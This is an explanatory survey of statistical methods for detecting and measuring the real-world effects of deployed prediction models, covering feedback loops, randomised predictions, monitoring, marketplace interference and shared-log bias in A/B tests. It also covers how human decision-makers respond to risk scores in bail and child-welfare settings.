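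After retraining, the survival model stabilizes but remains harmful. The new version predicts 20% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, the clinic keeps withholding radiotherapy from them, and 20% survive. The model is performatively stable, meaning that no other model has a lower loss on the data that this model's deployment produces, so more retraining would leave it unchanged.

Repeated retraining converges on a stable model if certain conditions hold. One is that the data respond only mildly to changes in the model, which isn't true at the hospital because of its cut-off. Even when all the conditions hold, errors carry over from one round to the next. For example, an unlucky sample in the first round changes whom the nurses phone, which changes the data for the second. Gao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, show that confidence regions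 based only on the latest sample can fail to contain the stable model far more often than their confidence level implies. One of their experiments used a program that routes tasks between language models and learns from the responses it chose to collect.

### Adding noise to a live model's predictions

An operator can test for feedback while a model is running. *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors* (Wager, Chamandy and colleagues, 2014) describes a search engine that predicts which results are news. Its classifier has learned that news gets many clicks. The search engine features results with high predictions, which brings them more clicks and raises their predictions further.

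A correlation between today's predictions and tomorrow's is no evidence of such a loop, because a story that is popular today will probably be popular tomorrow anyway. The test therefore adds a random component to today's predictions and checks whether it shows up in tomorrow's:

1. Compute today's prediction for each of n cases.
2. Draw a small random number for each case, with an average of zero, and publish the prediction plus this noise.
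3. In the next period, record the same model's new prediction for each case, before adding any new noise.
4. Regress the new predictions on the noise from step 2.

The estimated feedback is the slope

Cov(next prediction, noise) / Var(noise)

and, if the cases are independent, its standard error is approximately

√( Var(next prediction) / (n × Var(noise)) )

where Var(next prediction) is the natural variance of the predictions. If this is 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, and there are 100,000 cases, the standard error is √(1/(100,000 × 0.01)), or about 0.03. A slope of 0.2 would mean that raising today's prediction by 0.1 raises tomorrow's by 0.02, and the test would almost certainly detect it. It would usually miss a slope of 0.05.

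The analyst can make the test more precise by predicting tomorrow's prediction from today's and using only the residual. If this removes 90% of the natural variance, the standard error falls to 0.01. Wager and colleagues also replace the straight line with a flexible curve, because feedback often has a threshold. For example, if the search engine features only results with predictions above zero, small amounts of noise matter mainly for results close to zero.

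The noise is independent of everything else, so tomorrow's predictions can depend on it only if the published predictions changed something the model later read. The test therefore detects feedback even through channels nobody knew about. Engineers could test a known channel, such as the rule for featuring news, by switching it off, but in a large company, other models may be using the predictions in ways nobody has documented. The test can show that a feedback loop exists, but engineers would still have to find which channel it runs through.

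The evidence that the test works comes from a simulation. Wager and colleagues took about 100,000 records from the logs of a real search-engine classifier and used half of them to fit the model. To the other half they added artificial feedback, using about six rules that increased certain inputs when the published prediction was above zero. The test recovered the approximate shape of this feedback, even though the rules violated its assumption that feedback simply adds to the next prediction. They did not test whether the live classifier had any feedback.

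The test also misses effects that never return to the model's inputs. If featuring alarming stories makes readers anxious, the slope will be zero unless their anxiety changes something the classifier uses, such as clicks. The survival model's input is how fast a tumour grows, not whether the patient lives, so the test would show no feedback even if the predictions led to deaths. An analyst could regress any recorded outcome on the same noise, but the noise is so small that detecting an effect on anxiety or survival would usually require a huge sample. The test also can't detect an effect that is the same whatever the prediction, because the noise changes only the size of the prediction, not whether the company publishes one.

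### Assigning predictions at random

Analysts can test whether predictions change outcomes by assigning the predictions at random. *Actions Have Consequences* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2026) proposes doing this before training or deploying a model. A coin toss decides whether each case gets a positive or a negative prediction, people act on the predictions, and the analyst compares the outcomes of the two groups with a chi-squared test. Comparing the groups that a real model creates would not work, because a good model separates people whose outcomes would differ anyway.

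Let α₀ be the share who have the outcome after a negative prediction and α₁ the share after a positive one. Gower-Winter and Krempl estimate the number of cases needed in each group as

N = 3.841 × [2(α₀ + α₁) − (α₀ + α₁)²] / [2(α₀ − α₁)²]

where 3.841 is the critical value of the test at the 5% level. If the shares are 30% and 40%, N is about 175. If they are 30% and 31%, it is about 16,300.

These numbers are too low for most purposes. The formula sets the chi-squared statistic for the average result equal to the critical value. The actual statistic falls below that value by chance about half the time, so the test has only about 50% power. For 80% power, the analyst needs roughly twice as many cases, or about 360 in each group for the 10-point difference and 33,000 for the 1-point difference.

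Gower-Winter and Krempl use the term "regions of indistinguishability" for effects too small to detect with the available number of cases. By their formula, an increase of less than about 4 percentage points falls in this region if the outcome follows 30% of negative predictions and the analyst has 1,000 cases per group.

They could find no dataset collected to study this question, so they used records from a Japanese fashion website that had placed recommended clothes at random on the left, centre or right of the page. They treated position as the prediction and clicks as the outcome. They detected an effect of position on clicks in the men's section (p = 0.014) but not in the women's (p = 0.87). The effect was so small that they detected it in only about half of the random samples of 100,000 records from the men's data. An item's position is a display decision rather than a forecast, so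 the example illustrates the calculation better than it does performativity.

The test compares overall outcomes, so it can miss effects that cancel out across people. Researchers also have to wait for outcomes. A study of 30-day readmissions can finish in a few months, but a study of loan defaults may take years.

### The ethics of random predictions

A random prediction can harm someone who would have done better with a real one. Suppose the cancer clinic had used this test on patients with fast-growing tumours, giving radiotherapy only to those with a positive prediction. If 40% survive six months with radiotherapy and 20% without it, the test needs about 82 patients in each group for 80% power, and about 16 of the untreated patients would die within six months because they didn't get radiotherapy. If the clinic knew that these tumours respond to treatment, no ethics committee should approve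 the study. If experts didn't know, the study would resemble an ordinary clinical trial, and the committee would have to weigh those 16 deaths against 200 for every 1,000 patients under the new policy.

The test also involves deception, because doctors who know that the predictions are random will ignore them, and researchers would learn nothing about how doctors respond to real ones. A deceived doctor may make a serious decision based on a random prediction. An ethics committee might accept this for the order of products in a shop, but probably not for a mortality score.

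Some designs carry less risk than the full test. A hospital could randomise only patients close to the cut-off, whose scores give little reason to prefer either decision. It could add random patients to the list for follow-up calls without removing anyone. It could also randomise whether doctors see a genuine prediction or none, which gives them no false information and tests whether the model helps, a more useful thing to know. Each design measures a narrower effect than the full test does, or a different one.

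Gower-Winter and Krempl say it may be inappropriate to deploy a model at all in fields where its effects are subtle and testing for them would be too costly or unethical, unless some other method can detect them. That would rule out many medical models, including useful ones, but it would put the burden of proof on the people who want to deploy them.

### Six ways to monitor a readmission model

A hospital that keeps its model still has to know when the predictions have gone out of date. With the readmission score, the hospital can't tell from the observed rate of 15% whether the original prediction of 40% is still right, because the prediction is about how many high-risk patients would be readmitted without a call. If 100 of these patients miss their calls for reasons unrelated to their health, and 40 of them are readmitted, the prediction still holds.

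Feng and colleagues compare ways to answer this question continuously. In their case study, a model predicts each patient's risk of readmission with and without a follow-up appointment, and a clinician then decides whether to schedule one. The researchers consider three criteria for raising an alarm, each of which the hospital can check using ordinary records or by randomising who gets an appointment. The first two criteria use the model's positive predictive value (the share of patients predicted to be readmitted who actually are) and its negative predictive value (the share of patients predicted not to be readmitted who actually aren't).

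| The hospital raises an alarm if | Assumptions with randomised appointments | Assumptions with ordinary records |
|---|---|---|
| Average predictive values fall below a threshold | Overlap, which the design ensures | Overlap, and a record of every confounder |
| Predictive values fall below a threshold in a chosen subgroup | Overlap, which the design ensures | Overlap, and a record of every confounder |
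| Predicted risks are too extreme in any subgroup | None | A record of every confounder |

All six procedures keep a running total of evidence that the model has got worse. Suppose the hospital wants a positive predictive value of at least 40%. For each patient predicted to be readmitted, it adds 0.4 to the total if the patient is not readmitted and subtracts 0.6 if the patient is. If the true value is 40%, these changes cancel out on average. If it is 30%, the total rises by about 0.1 per patient. The hospital raises an alarm when the total crosses a limit chosen to keep false alarms rare. The procedures based on predictive values correct for clinicians' choices by weighting patients by the inverse probability of the treatment they received.

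Feng and colleagues simulated 12 kinds of deterioration, all starting after the 500th patient. They varied how much risk rose, whether it rose for everyone or only for a subgroup, and whether it rose for patients with or without an appointment. A naive procedure that ignored the clinicians' response was the fastest to detect deterioration when the change affected everyone, partly because the predictive value had already dropped when the model was deployed, but in some other cases it was among the slowest.

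Among the procedures that allowed for the response, checking for overly extreme risks consistently detected deterioration best. Randomising appointments sped up detection when risk rose among patients with an appointment, but slowed it when risk rose among those without one. This was because clinicians gave fewer appointments when the choice was theirs, so ordinary records contained more patients without one.

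They conclude that checking for extreme risks in ordinary records is a reasonable choice for this model. Unlike the other two procedures that use ordinary records, it doesn't require a preliminary study of how clinicians assign appointments. It also avoids false alarms when there is no overlap. This matters because overlap tends to disappear as a model becomes more accurate and clinicians follow it more closely. But its alarms are harder to interpret, because the model may have been badly calibrated in some small subgroup from the start. The method also fails if clinicians act on something the records omit, such as how frail a patient looks.

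The six procedures monitor whether the model's predictions are correct for a given treatment, not whether the model helps patients. The model could pass all six checks even if clinicians ignored its predictions or responded to them badly.

### Estimating a platform's influence without randomisation

Outsiders usually can't randomise a platform's predictions. In *Causal Inference out of Control*, Cheng, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) study when outsiders could estimate a platform's influence on its users from records alone. The difficulty is again overlap, since a recommender may always give the same recommendations to people with the same viewing history.

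Cheng and colleagues escape this problem by modelling how viewing and recommendations affect each other over time. With x for viewing and u for recommendations in week t,

x_t = f(x_{t−1}) + g(u_{t−1}) + shock_t

u_t = h(x_t) + r(u_{t−1})

The function g is the effect the analyst wants to estimate. The 2023 version of the paper calls this effect the steerability of consumption, and the 2024 version calls it performativity.

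Suppose Ana and Ben each watch five hours of videos about cryptocurrency this week. Last week the app recommended 8 such videos to Ana and 4 to Ben. It now recommends two videos for each hour watched plus half of last week's number, so Ana gets 14 and Ben gets 12. Next week Ana watches 6.0 hours and Ben 5.6. Their viewing this week was the same, so Ana's extra 0.4 hours come from her two extra recommendations or from chance. If the difference still averaged 0.4 hours over many such pairs, the effect would be 0.2 hours per recommendation.

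Comparing people who have the same viewing but different past recommendations requires two shocks, which are changes in viewing that neither past viewing nor recommendations caused, such as a change set off by a jump in the price of Bitcoin. An earlier shock makes last week's recommendations differ between people, and a second shock this week lets some of those people end up with the same viewing. Cheng and colleagues prove that shocks in the two preceding periods are enough to identify the effect of recommendations on viewing, and that a single shock is generally not enough if the analyst observes only one earlier period. They advise auditors to look at periods just after unexpected news.

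The result replaces randomisation with several other assumptions:

- Only the previous period matters directly, so any lasting habit has to be included in x.
- The effects of viewing and recommendations add together.
- Shocks are independent from one period to the next.
- The platform responds enough to changes in viewing for the shocks to alter its recommendations.

An auditor who knows how the platform works could check the last assumption, but the others are harder to defend. The first fails if recommendations from a month ago changed whom people follow, as X's algorithm did, and the auditor has no record of those follows. The third fails if a news story runs for two weeks.

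Cheng and colleagues tested how much the first assumption helps with overlap, using American avocado sales from 2015 to 2018. Price stood in for the platform's action, and purchases stood in for viewing. When they adjusted for purchases in one or three earlier periods, every purchase history occurred with both high and low prices. With nine periods, half of the histories never occurred with a high price. Using a shorter history therefore preserved overlap, but the test can't show that the older purchases were irrelevant.

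### Predictive policing

Software that predicts where crime will occur can create a feedback loop when police record crimes mainly in the places it sends them. Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but police have recorded 60 crimes in the first and 40 in the second. The software sends each patrol to the district with more recorded crime, and half of all patrols record a crime.

| | First district | Second district | First district's share |
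|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| After 100 patrols | 110 | 40 | 73% |
| After 1,000 patrols | 560 | 40 | 93% |

The software predicted more crime in the first district, and the records now appear to confirm that prediction. Choosing districts at random in proportion to their recorded crime would slow this feedback loop but not correct it. The first district's share of recorded crime would remain 60% on average, even though the two districts are equally safe. Including crimes that residents report themselves would weaken the loop, because the second district's total could then grow without a patrol.

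*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017) analyses predictive policing systems with urn models, in which each draw of a coloured ball changes the odds of the next draw. The paper builds on a 2016 simulation by Lum and Isaac and uses their implementation of PredPol, the best-known commercial system. It shows mathematically and in simulations why existing methods fail, and proposes corrections that police could apply without changing the prediction software. The results show that a feedback loop can arise under the model's assumptions, but they do not measure how much patrols have distorted any real city's crime records.

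A police force could measure the distortion by sending some patrols to districts chosen by coin toss. In the example, 1,000 random patrols would record about 250 crimes in each district, showing that the two are equally safe. The force could also use the noise test, randomly raising or lowering each district's predicted crime by a small amount and checking whether its later predictions move in the same direction. But with a fixed number of patrols, raising one district's prediction takes officers away from another, so the districts are not independent cases and the simple standard error does not apply.

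## When one person's exposure changes another person's outcome

Many systems divide up something scarce, such as patrols, hotel rooms, jobs or readers' attention, so exposing one person to the model changes what is left for others. For example, a patrol that goes to one district can't go to another. This kind of interference can make even a perfectly randomised experiment give the wrong answer.

### A gain that disappears

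Suppose 200 guests want a room in a town with 100 rooms. A booking site gives a randomly chosen half of them, group A, a model that finds rooms faster.

| | Group A: guests who get a room | Group B: guests who get a room |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has the model | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| Only group A has it | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| Everybody has it | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 |

An analyst who compares the group that has the model with group B, which doesn't, finds a gain of 20 bookings. But the town has only 100 rooms, so giving everybody the model would add no bookings. Half of the apparent gain is the 10 rooms that group B lost, so harm to people without the model makes the model look better.

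The direct effect is the change in a guest's chances from getting the model while everyone else's access stays the same. Here it is +20 percentage points, and it is the effect a guest cares about when deciding whether to use the model. The spillover effect is the change caused by other people's access. For group B, it is −10 points. The total effect is the difference between everybody having the model and nobody having it, which a regulator needs to know when deciding whether to allow it. Here the total effect is zero.

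A simple model of interference connects these effects:

Y_i = α + β × Z_i + γ × ρ_i + error

Suppose person i's expected outcome is α + βZ_i + γρ_i, where Z_i is 1 if that person has the model and 0 otherwise, and ρ_i is the share of that person's rivals who have it. In the example, α is 50%, β is +20 points and γ is −20 points. An ordinary experiment estimates β, because people in both groups face the same share of rivals with the model. The total effect of giving everyone the model, compared with giving it to no one, is β + γ, which is zero in this example.

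When β and γ have the same sign, the experiment understates the total effect. If a ranked feed raises poor sleep by 2 points directly, and late-night links from friends add another point once everyone has the feed, the experimental estimate is 2 points instead of 3. In markets, β and γ usually have opposite signs, and the experiment overstates the effect. Holtz and Aral (2020) cite an analysis of an eBay email campaign in which ignoring interference roughly doubled the estimated effect. They also cite simulated tests of search algorithms in which the estimates overstated the true effects by more than 100%.

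### Randomising whole clusters

One remedy is to randomise clusters of people who compete mainly with each other, such as everyone looking for a room in the same town. If half of the clusters get the model and a share q of each person's rivals is in that person's cluster, the experiment estimates β + q × γ. With q = 0.8, the false gain in the example shrinks from 20 points to 4.

Holtz, Lobel and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Experiments Using Cluster Randomization*, measured how much difference this makes on Airbnb. Guests' booking fees went up for listings in the treatment group and down for those in the comparison group. The researchers grouped listings that the same people tended to view in one search session into clusters of at most 1,000. They then ran two experiments side by side, assigning the fee to each listing separately in a random quarter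 of the clusters and to whole clusters in the rest. The test covered 2,602,782 listings and ran from 16 to 21 March 2019.

Randomising individual listings gave an estimated loss of 0.345 bookings per listing, while randomising clusters gave a loss of 0.277, so at least 19.76% of the first estimate was interference bias. The true share is probably higher, because guests also compare listings from different clusters. Holtz and colleagues think guests who saw a mixture of fees moved to the cheaper listings, which added bookings to the comparison group. Hosts copying each other is a less likely explanation, because only about a fifth of them had looked at a rival's page in their area in the previous month.

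A machine-learning model that sets prices would move customers around in the same way as a fee. Cooprider and Nassiri's *Science of price experimentation at Amazon* describes tests in which an updated machine-learning algorithm prices some products and the existing one prices the others. If the new algorithm lowers the price of one kettle, some of that kettle's extra sales will probably come from kettles in the comparison group.

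The price of clustering is precision. If a cluster has m members whose outcomes have a correlation of r, the variance of the estimate grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × r

Airbnb's randomised clusters held about 330 listings on average. At that size, even a correlation of 0.01 between outcomes in the same cluster would multiply the variance by 4.3 and roughly double the standard error. Clusters also have to group listings that actually compete with each other, because clusters drawn at random would hardly reduce the bias. Holtz and colleagues prove that clustering never increases the bias in a linear model like the one above, provided that all the direct effects have the same sign as each other and so do all the spillovers.

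To measure the spillover itself, the analyst can vary the share of people treated from cluster to cluster. For example, half of the guests would get the model in some towns, and none would in others. Among guests without the model, the rate would be 40% in the half-treated towns and 50% in the untreated ones. The difference is the 10-point loss that the original experiment could not separate from the gain.

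### Switching the whole market on and off

In a switchback experiment, the operator uses the model for the whole market in randomly chosen periods and for nobody in the others. Guests competing in the same hour or day then all have the same exposure to the model.

Randomising by time period works badly when one period affects the next. Suppose a new ranking raises bookings from 100 to 110 a day, but a fifth of each day's bookings depend on what guests saw the day before. If the site tosses a coin each morning to choose the ranking, it will average 109 bookings on days with the new ranking and 101 on the others, and measure a gain of 8 instead of 10. Longer periods reduce the error but leave fewer periods to randomise, since a year has only 52 weeks. Holtz and colleagues note that people often return to Airbnb over days or weeks before they book.

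Demand also changes for other reasons. Umbrella sales, for example, rise in the rainy season whichever algorithm is running (Li, Wang and Wang, 2025, *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing*). Randomly switching between algorithms balances such changes only over many periods. The design is close to useless for slow side effects, because habits such as late bedtimes outlast each switch.

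### Modelling who affects whom

Without changing the design, the analyst can record how many of each person's rivals had the model, estimate β and γ, and add the two estimates. This works only if ρ varies, there is a record of who competes with whom, and the formula is correct.

An analyst who uses the wrong formula can miss a spillover completely. Suppose the town has 110 rooms and two groups of 100 guests, and the model raises each group's bookings from 50 to 60 as long as rooms remain. When only group A has the model, 60 + 50 = 110 guests want rooms and all of them get one. The analyst sees no spillover and predicts that a full launch will add 10 bookings per 100 guests. But when both groups have the model, 120 guests want the 110 rooms, so the gain is only 5 bookings per 100 guests.

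Some platforms can randomise both buyers and sellers and apply the change only when a treated buyer meets a treated seller. Holtz and colleagues cite work showing that this design reduces bias without much loss of precision. Many changes can't be tested this way. For example, a site can't give a host a new pricing tool for some guests and not for others.

### Recommenders that learn from each other's users

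Two groups can also affect each other without competing for anything. When a company tests a new recommender against an old one, it usually retrains both on a single log of everyone's clicks. Each recommender then learns from the other's users. *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (Brennan, Lin and colleagues, 2023) calls the resulting error symbiosis bias.

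Suppose a new algorithm shows people more untested posts, which makes its log more informative. Users click on 10 posts a week under either algorithm before it learns from recent data. Either algorithm gains 4 clicks a week by learning from a full log of the new algorithm's users, or 1 by learning from a full log of the old algorithm's users. Half a log adds half as much.

| | Clicks, new algorithm | Clicks, old algorithm | Difference |
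|---|---|---|---|
| Truth: each algorithm serves everybody | 14 | 11 | 3 |
| Test with a shared log | 12.5 | 12.5 | 0 |
| Test with separate logs | 12 | 10.5 | 1.5 |
| Test on clusters, with a fifth of learning crossing between clusters | 13.7 | 11.3 | 2.4 |

When both algorithms train on a shared log, the new one seems no better than the old one because the old one also learns from the new one's exploration. Separate logs prevent this, but each algorithm then has half the data it would have after a launch. A shared log can also hide side effects. If a new ranking collects more clicks on angry posts, the old model will also learn to show more of them, and the difference between the groups will understate the harm.

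Brennan and colleagues simulated 100 users, 1,000 items and four algorithms. In the worst cases, testing with a shared log overstated by nearly a factor of ten how often users took up recommendations. Clustering, separate logs, and a design that splits both users and items all reduced the bias. At the setting they highlight, splitting both generally worked best and clustering worst, though clustering did not introduce a new bias from smaller logs or fewer items.

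Brennan and colleagues also found signs of interference, where one person's exposure changes another's outcome, on a large commercial recommender. In an experiment that randomised countries, the treatment promoted recently published content. People in the comparison countries also started watching or reading more of it, and the increase was larger in countries whose users shared more interests with those in the treated countries. They acknowledge that this before-and-after pattern is not rigorous proof, since countries with similar tastes may also follow the same trends.

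When two algorithms are tested with a shared log, even their ranking can be wrong, and Li and colleagues work out when this happens. Their theorems concern algorithms that repeatedly choose among a few options. A greedy algorithm always picks the option with the best average so far, so on its own it can abandon the best option after one unlucky result and never return to it. If it shares a log with an algorithm that keeps exploring, the shared data correct the mistake without the greedy algorithm having to explore. It therefore wins the test but performs poorly after the company launches it and the exploration stops. The ranking is still correct when the worse algorithm is worse because it explores too much.

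Li and colleagues propose a check that fits the way companies already release software. The company gradually moves more users to the algorithm that appeared better in the test. If overall performance falls as it does so, that algorithm was probably the wrong choice.

A shared log can also bring back confounding. Suppose the new model takes whether a visitor is on a night shift as an input and the old one doesn't. In the shared log, night work affects both what people saw and what they clicked, and the old model can't adjust for it. *Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems* (2025) shows in a simulation that such confounding can disappear after a day when a model retrains only on its own latest log, but persists when two models under test share a log.

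The newest proposed fix, from *BAFF* (Oh, Youn and colleagues, 2026), keeps only part of the rival model's log. The researchers work at Dable, a Korean advertising company whose models choose an ad and bid for the space to show it. For each auction the rival won, the method checks how the model being trained would have ranked the chosen ad and what it would have bid. It discards the record if the model would have ranked the ad too low or bid too far below the rival. In simulations, a filter that kept about a fifth of the rival's records brought the model closer to one trained without interference than sharing the full logs or keeping them separate did.

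They then compared five models on live traffic. The reference model had trained while serving all the traffic, so no competing model had affected its training data.

| Training data | Cost per click, local currency (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Reference | 19.58 (13.33 to 32.16) |
| Shared log | 9.73 (5.95 to 20.08) |
| Separate log | 10.74 (7.08 to 16.59) |
| Shared log, filtered by bid | 20.02 (12.16 to 34.61) |
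| Shared log, filtered by bid and ad | 24.94 (10.78 to 131.49) |

The bid filter came closest to matching the reference model, which was the aim. But the comparison covered only one advertiser for three days, and the intervals overlap. The reference model was also trained on data from earlier days than the other four models, which might explain part of the gap. These results can't show how well the method works, but it looks worth testing elsewhere.

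### Writers who adapt to the ranking

In feeds, interference can also occur through the people who supply the content. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that people who post learn from the ranking which messages spread, and that this changes what everyone can read. Ranking could therefore do serious long-term damage even if its short-term effects on readers' opinions are weak.

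For example, suppose 20% of posts were angry before a platform introduced ranking. Writers then notice that angry posts spread, and the share rises to 30%. The ranked feed favours these posts, so 36% of what it displays is angry, compared with 30% for a holdout group whose feed shows the newest posts first. An experiment comparing the two groups finds an effect of 6 points. The total effect is 16 points, but the experiment misses 10 of them because the change in what people write also affects the holdout group's feed.

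The same gap affects the experiment that cut some 15,000 people's exposure to untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram by about 70%. That was far too few people for publishers to notice, so the experiment leaves open what publishers would write if a platform did the same for everyone, although the headline of AdNews' *STUDY* (2026) was that the cut had "changed nothing".

Clementson's article is a commentary, and the size of the supply effect is much less certain than its direction. The political scientist Kevin Munger argues that the audience's influence on producers is by far the largest effect of social media, but he bases this on his own model of supply and demand. In one experiment, people whose browsers hid toxic posts also wrote fewer toxic posts, which suggests an effect in the same direction through a different mechanism.

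To test this directly, a platform could stop rewarding engagement when it ranks the posts of some randomly chosen writers, then compare what they and other writers publish over the following year. Writers compete for the same readers, however, so this test has the same problem as the hotel example. Li and colleagues describe a test that boosts 1% of new posts. Those posts rank above the other 99%, which they could not do if every new post got the boost. Analysts can correct for this by placing the 1% where they would have ranked if every new post had been boosted. That gives each post the right audience, but it doesn't correct for untreated writers copying treated ones. If that happens, the platform has to randomise whole communities, languages or countries.

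### When nobody is left untreated

Once a system reaches nearly everyone, it also changes the environment of the holdout group, as happened at Twitter. Estimating the total effect then requires a comparison with a separate market, a comparison over time, or a model.

Comparing two markets requires that a policy in one not affect outcomes in the other. Suppose a country bans engagement ranking and the share of angry posts there falls by 10 percentage points. A neighbouring country keeps it, but many writers serve readers in both countries, so its share falls by 4 points. Difference-in-differences gives an effect of 6 points because it subtracts the spillover along with the background trend. A country with another language would be less exposed to the spillover but also less likely to have followed the same trend.

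If a change reaches every market at once, researchers can only compare outcomes over time. This comparison has the weaknesses that Bagchi and colleagues encountered when they studied Facebook's emergency measures.

Researchers can measure some effects separately and combine them in a model. Suppose an experiment shows that ranking gives angry posts a 30% larger audience. If writers produce 2% more angry posts for every 10% increase in audience, ranking raises the number of angry posts by about 6%. If they produce 5% more, the increase is about 15%. The analyst should report both figures until someone has measured how writers respond.

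## Tracing an effect to the model, its human users and individual cases

Courts, hospitals and welfare agencies usually give a model's output to a person who then decides what to do. The model's effect depends on how that person responds, so analysts often want to know which part of the effect came through the human decision. People who think a model has harmed them ask whether it harmed them in particular, which is harder to answer.

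### The same kind of score, different readers

Some US courts use a risk score called the Public Safety Assessment when deciding how to release people after an arrest. It rates the risk that someone will miss court or commit a new crime, and flags an elevated risk of violent crime. Its inputs are age and criminal history, not race or gender. A separate formula turns the ratings into a recommendation for either cash bail or a signature bond, which requires a promise to return to court but no deposit.

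In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) tested the score in Dane County, Wisconsin. Clerks numbered cases as they arrived, and the judge saw the score and recommendation only when the case number was even. The table shows how often the judge required cash bail in the first 1,891 cases.

| Cash bail required | Score withheld | Score shown |
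|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 25.2% | 25.6% |
| Women | 20.9% | 16.2% |
| Men | 26.4% | 28.2% |
| White men | 24.1% | 26.6% |
| Non-white men | 28.7% | 29.9% |

Showing the score barely changed the overall rate, but the gap between men and women grew from 5.5 to 12.0 percentage points. Chance could explain this, since the 95% interval for the 6.6-point change runs from about −2 to 15. Imai and colleagues found a significantly wider gender gap among people who would commit a violent crime if released on lenient terms, but that finding depends on an extra assumption, discussed below. They found no clear effect on racial differences among men, and describe all these results as preliminary.

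Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, used the same trial to ask whether the score made the judge's decisions more accurate. The judge can make two kinds of mistake: giving a signature bond to someone who then commits a crime, and requiring cash bail from someone who would have behaved without it. Nobody can observe the second kind. But because the judge saw the score in a random half of cases, the share of people who would behave on a signature bond is the same in both groups, apart from chance. If the judge gives signature bonds to fewer of these people in one group, unnecessary cash bail must rise by the same amount. The change in the error rate is therefore

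(change in the share given a signature bond who offend) − (change in the share given a signature bond who behave)

where both shares are out of all cases. In the counts from Imai and colleagues, showing the score lowered the first share by 1.07 points and raised the second by 0.67, so errors about new crimes fell by 1.74 points. The interval is roughly −9 to +6. Ben-Michael and colleagues likewise found no significant improvement, although showing the score made the judge agree with its recommendation 5.6 points more often (standard error 2.0). Following the recommendation every time would have done worse than the judge, mainly by requiring cash bail from more people who didn't need it.

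All of this describes one judge. The American Constitution Society (2018), a legal organisation, reported that judges in Kentucky and Virginia varied greatly in how closely they followed such recommendations. It also found that reforms built around risk scores had little or no effect on incarceration rates in either state.

In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (2024), Albright separates the effect of a recommendation from the effect of the score behind it. Judges in Kentucky already saw each defendant's risk score before June 2011, when they began to receive recommendations as well. According to a summary of the design in Plausibly Exogenous' *Algorithmic Help* (2023), the recommendations came only with scores below a cut-off, so defendants above it can serve as a comparison group. The scoring formula did not change when the recommendations began, since the same one was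 in force from March 2011 to July 2013, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis.

Albright found that recommendations for leniency increased lenient bail by 50%, even though judges could already see the scores they were based on. If judges had used the system only to predict misconduct, the recommendations should have made no difference. The proposed explanation is that a judge who releases someone who then offends faces less blame if the system recommended leniency. Judges also overrode these recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same score.

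Suppose judges grant lenient bail to 40% of low-scoring defendants of either race before the change, then follow the new recommendation for 65% of white and 55% of Black defendants. Both groups benefit, but there is now a 10-point gap between people with the same scores. An audit of the score's accuracy would not detect this gap. The estimate of 50% is less reliable than one from a randomized trial because it includes the effect of anything else that changed for low-scoring defendants in June 2011.

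### A child-welfare trial

A score can also narrow disparities. *Better Together* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes a trial in a Colorado county where teams of social workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. A model predicted each child's chance of removal to foster care within two years, displayed as a score from 1 to 20. The researchers randomised households, so a family reported again stayed in its original group. The trial covered 4,681 children over 17 months, and workers recorded looking at the score in at least 73% of the decisions for which they had it.

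Among the 3,431 children referred in the first year, those in the control group averaged 0.210 later hospital visits for injuries. Access to the score reduced this by 0.060, or 29%, with an interval from about 6% to 51%. Reducing injuries was one purpose of the programme, but the model's objective was to predict removals. Grimon and Mills had not planned to restrict the hospital results to the first year, but they report that the results hold for the full sample. Visits for cancer and Covid, which the score should not affect, did not change.

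Workers investigated about as many families as before, and they did not simply pick those with high scores. Their notes suggest that a ready-made summary of the family's history let them focus on the new allegation, which the model did not use. In the control group, Black, Hispanic, female and low-income children suffered more harm than others, and access to the score roughly halved these gaps. It also lowered the investigation rate for low-scoring Black children to about that of other low-scoring children. The racial results need replication, because only 3.6% of the sample, or about 170 children, were recorded as Black, and race was unknown for 29%.

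In a similar trial in Northampton County, Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, studied 4,752 referrals and found that supervisors who saw a score increased foster-care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and there was no evidence that racial disparities widened. In Colorado, the benefit seems to have come from the attention the score freed up rather than from staff acting on high scores. An agency that adopts a score therefore can't assume its staff will respond in either way.

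### Direct, indirect and path-specific effects

To divide an effect between the human decision and other routes, the analyst draws a graph with arrows from the score to the decision and from the decision to the outcome. A third arrow, from the score straight to the outcome, represents any effect that bypasses the decision. Let T be 1 if the caseworker sees the score and 0 otherwise, D(t) the decision under T = t, and Y(t, d) the outcome under T = t and decision d. Then

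total effect = E[Y(1, D(1))] − E[Y(0, D(0))]

direct effect = E[Y(1, D(0))] − E[Y(0, D(0))]

indirect effect = E[Y(1, D(1))] − E[Y(1, D(0))]

The direct effect is the change in the outcome from introducing the score while keeping each decision as it would have been without the score. The indirect effect is the further change in the outcome when the decisions then change too. The two add up to the total effect.

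Suppose a benefits office shows caseworkers a fraud score and also tells claimants that software is checking them. Caseworkers suspend 20% of claims when they don't see the score and 30% when they do. Severe anxiety affects 10% of claimants whose payments continue and 30% of those whose payments stop, and knowing about the software adds 3 percentage points to both rates.

| | Severe anxiety |
|---|---|
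| No score | 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 30% = 14% |
| Score in use, decisions as they would have been without it | 0.8 × 13% + 0.2 × 33% = 17% |
| Score in use, decisions change | 0.7 × 13% + 0.3 × 33% = 19% |

The total effect is 5 points, of which 3 are direct and 2 pass through caseworkers' decisions. Retraining caseworkers could therefore remove at most 2 of the 5 points, unless it made them suspend fewer claims than they did before the model was deployed.

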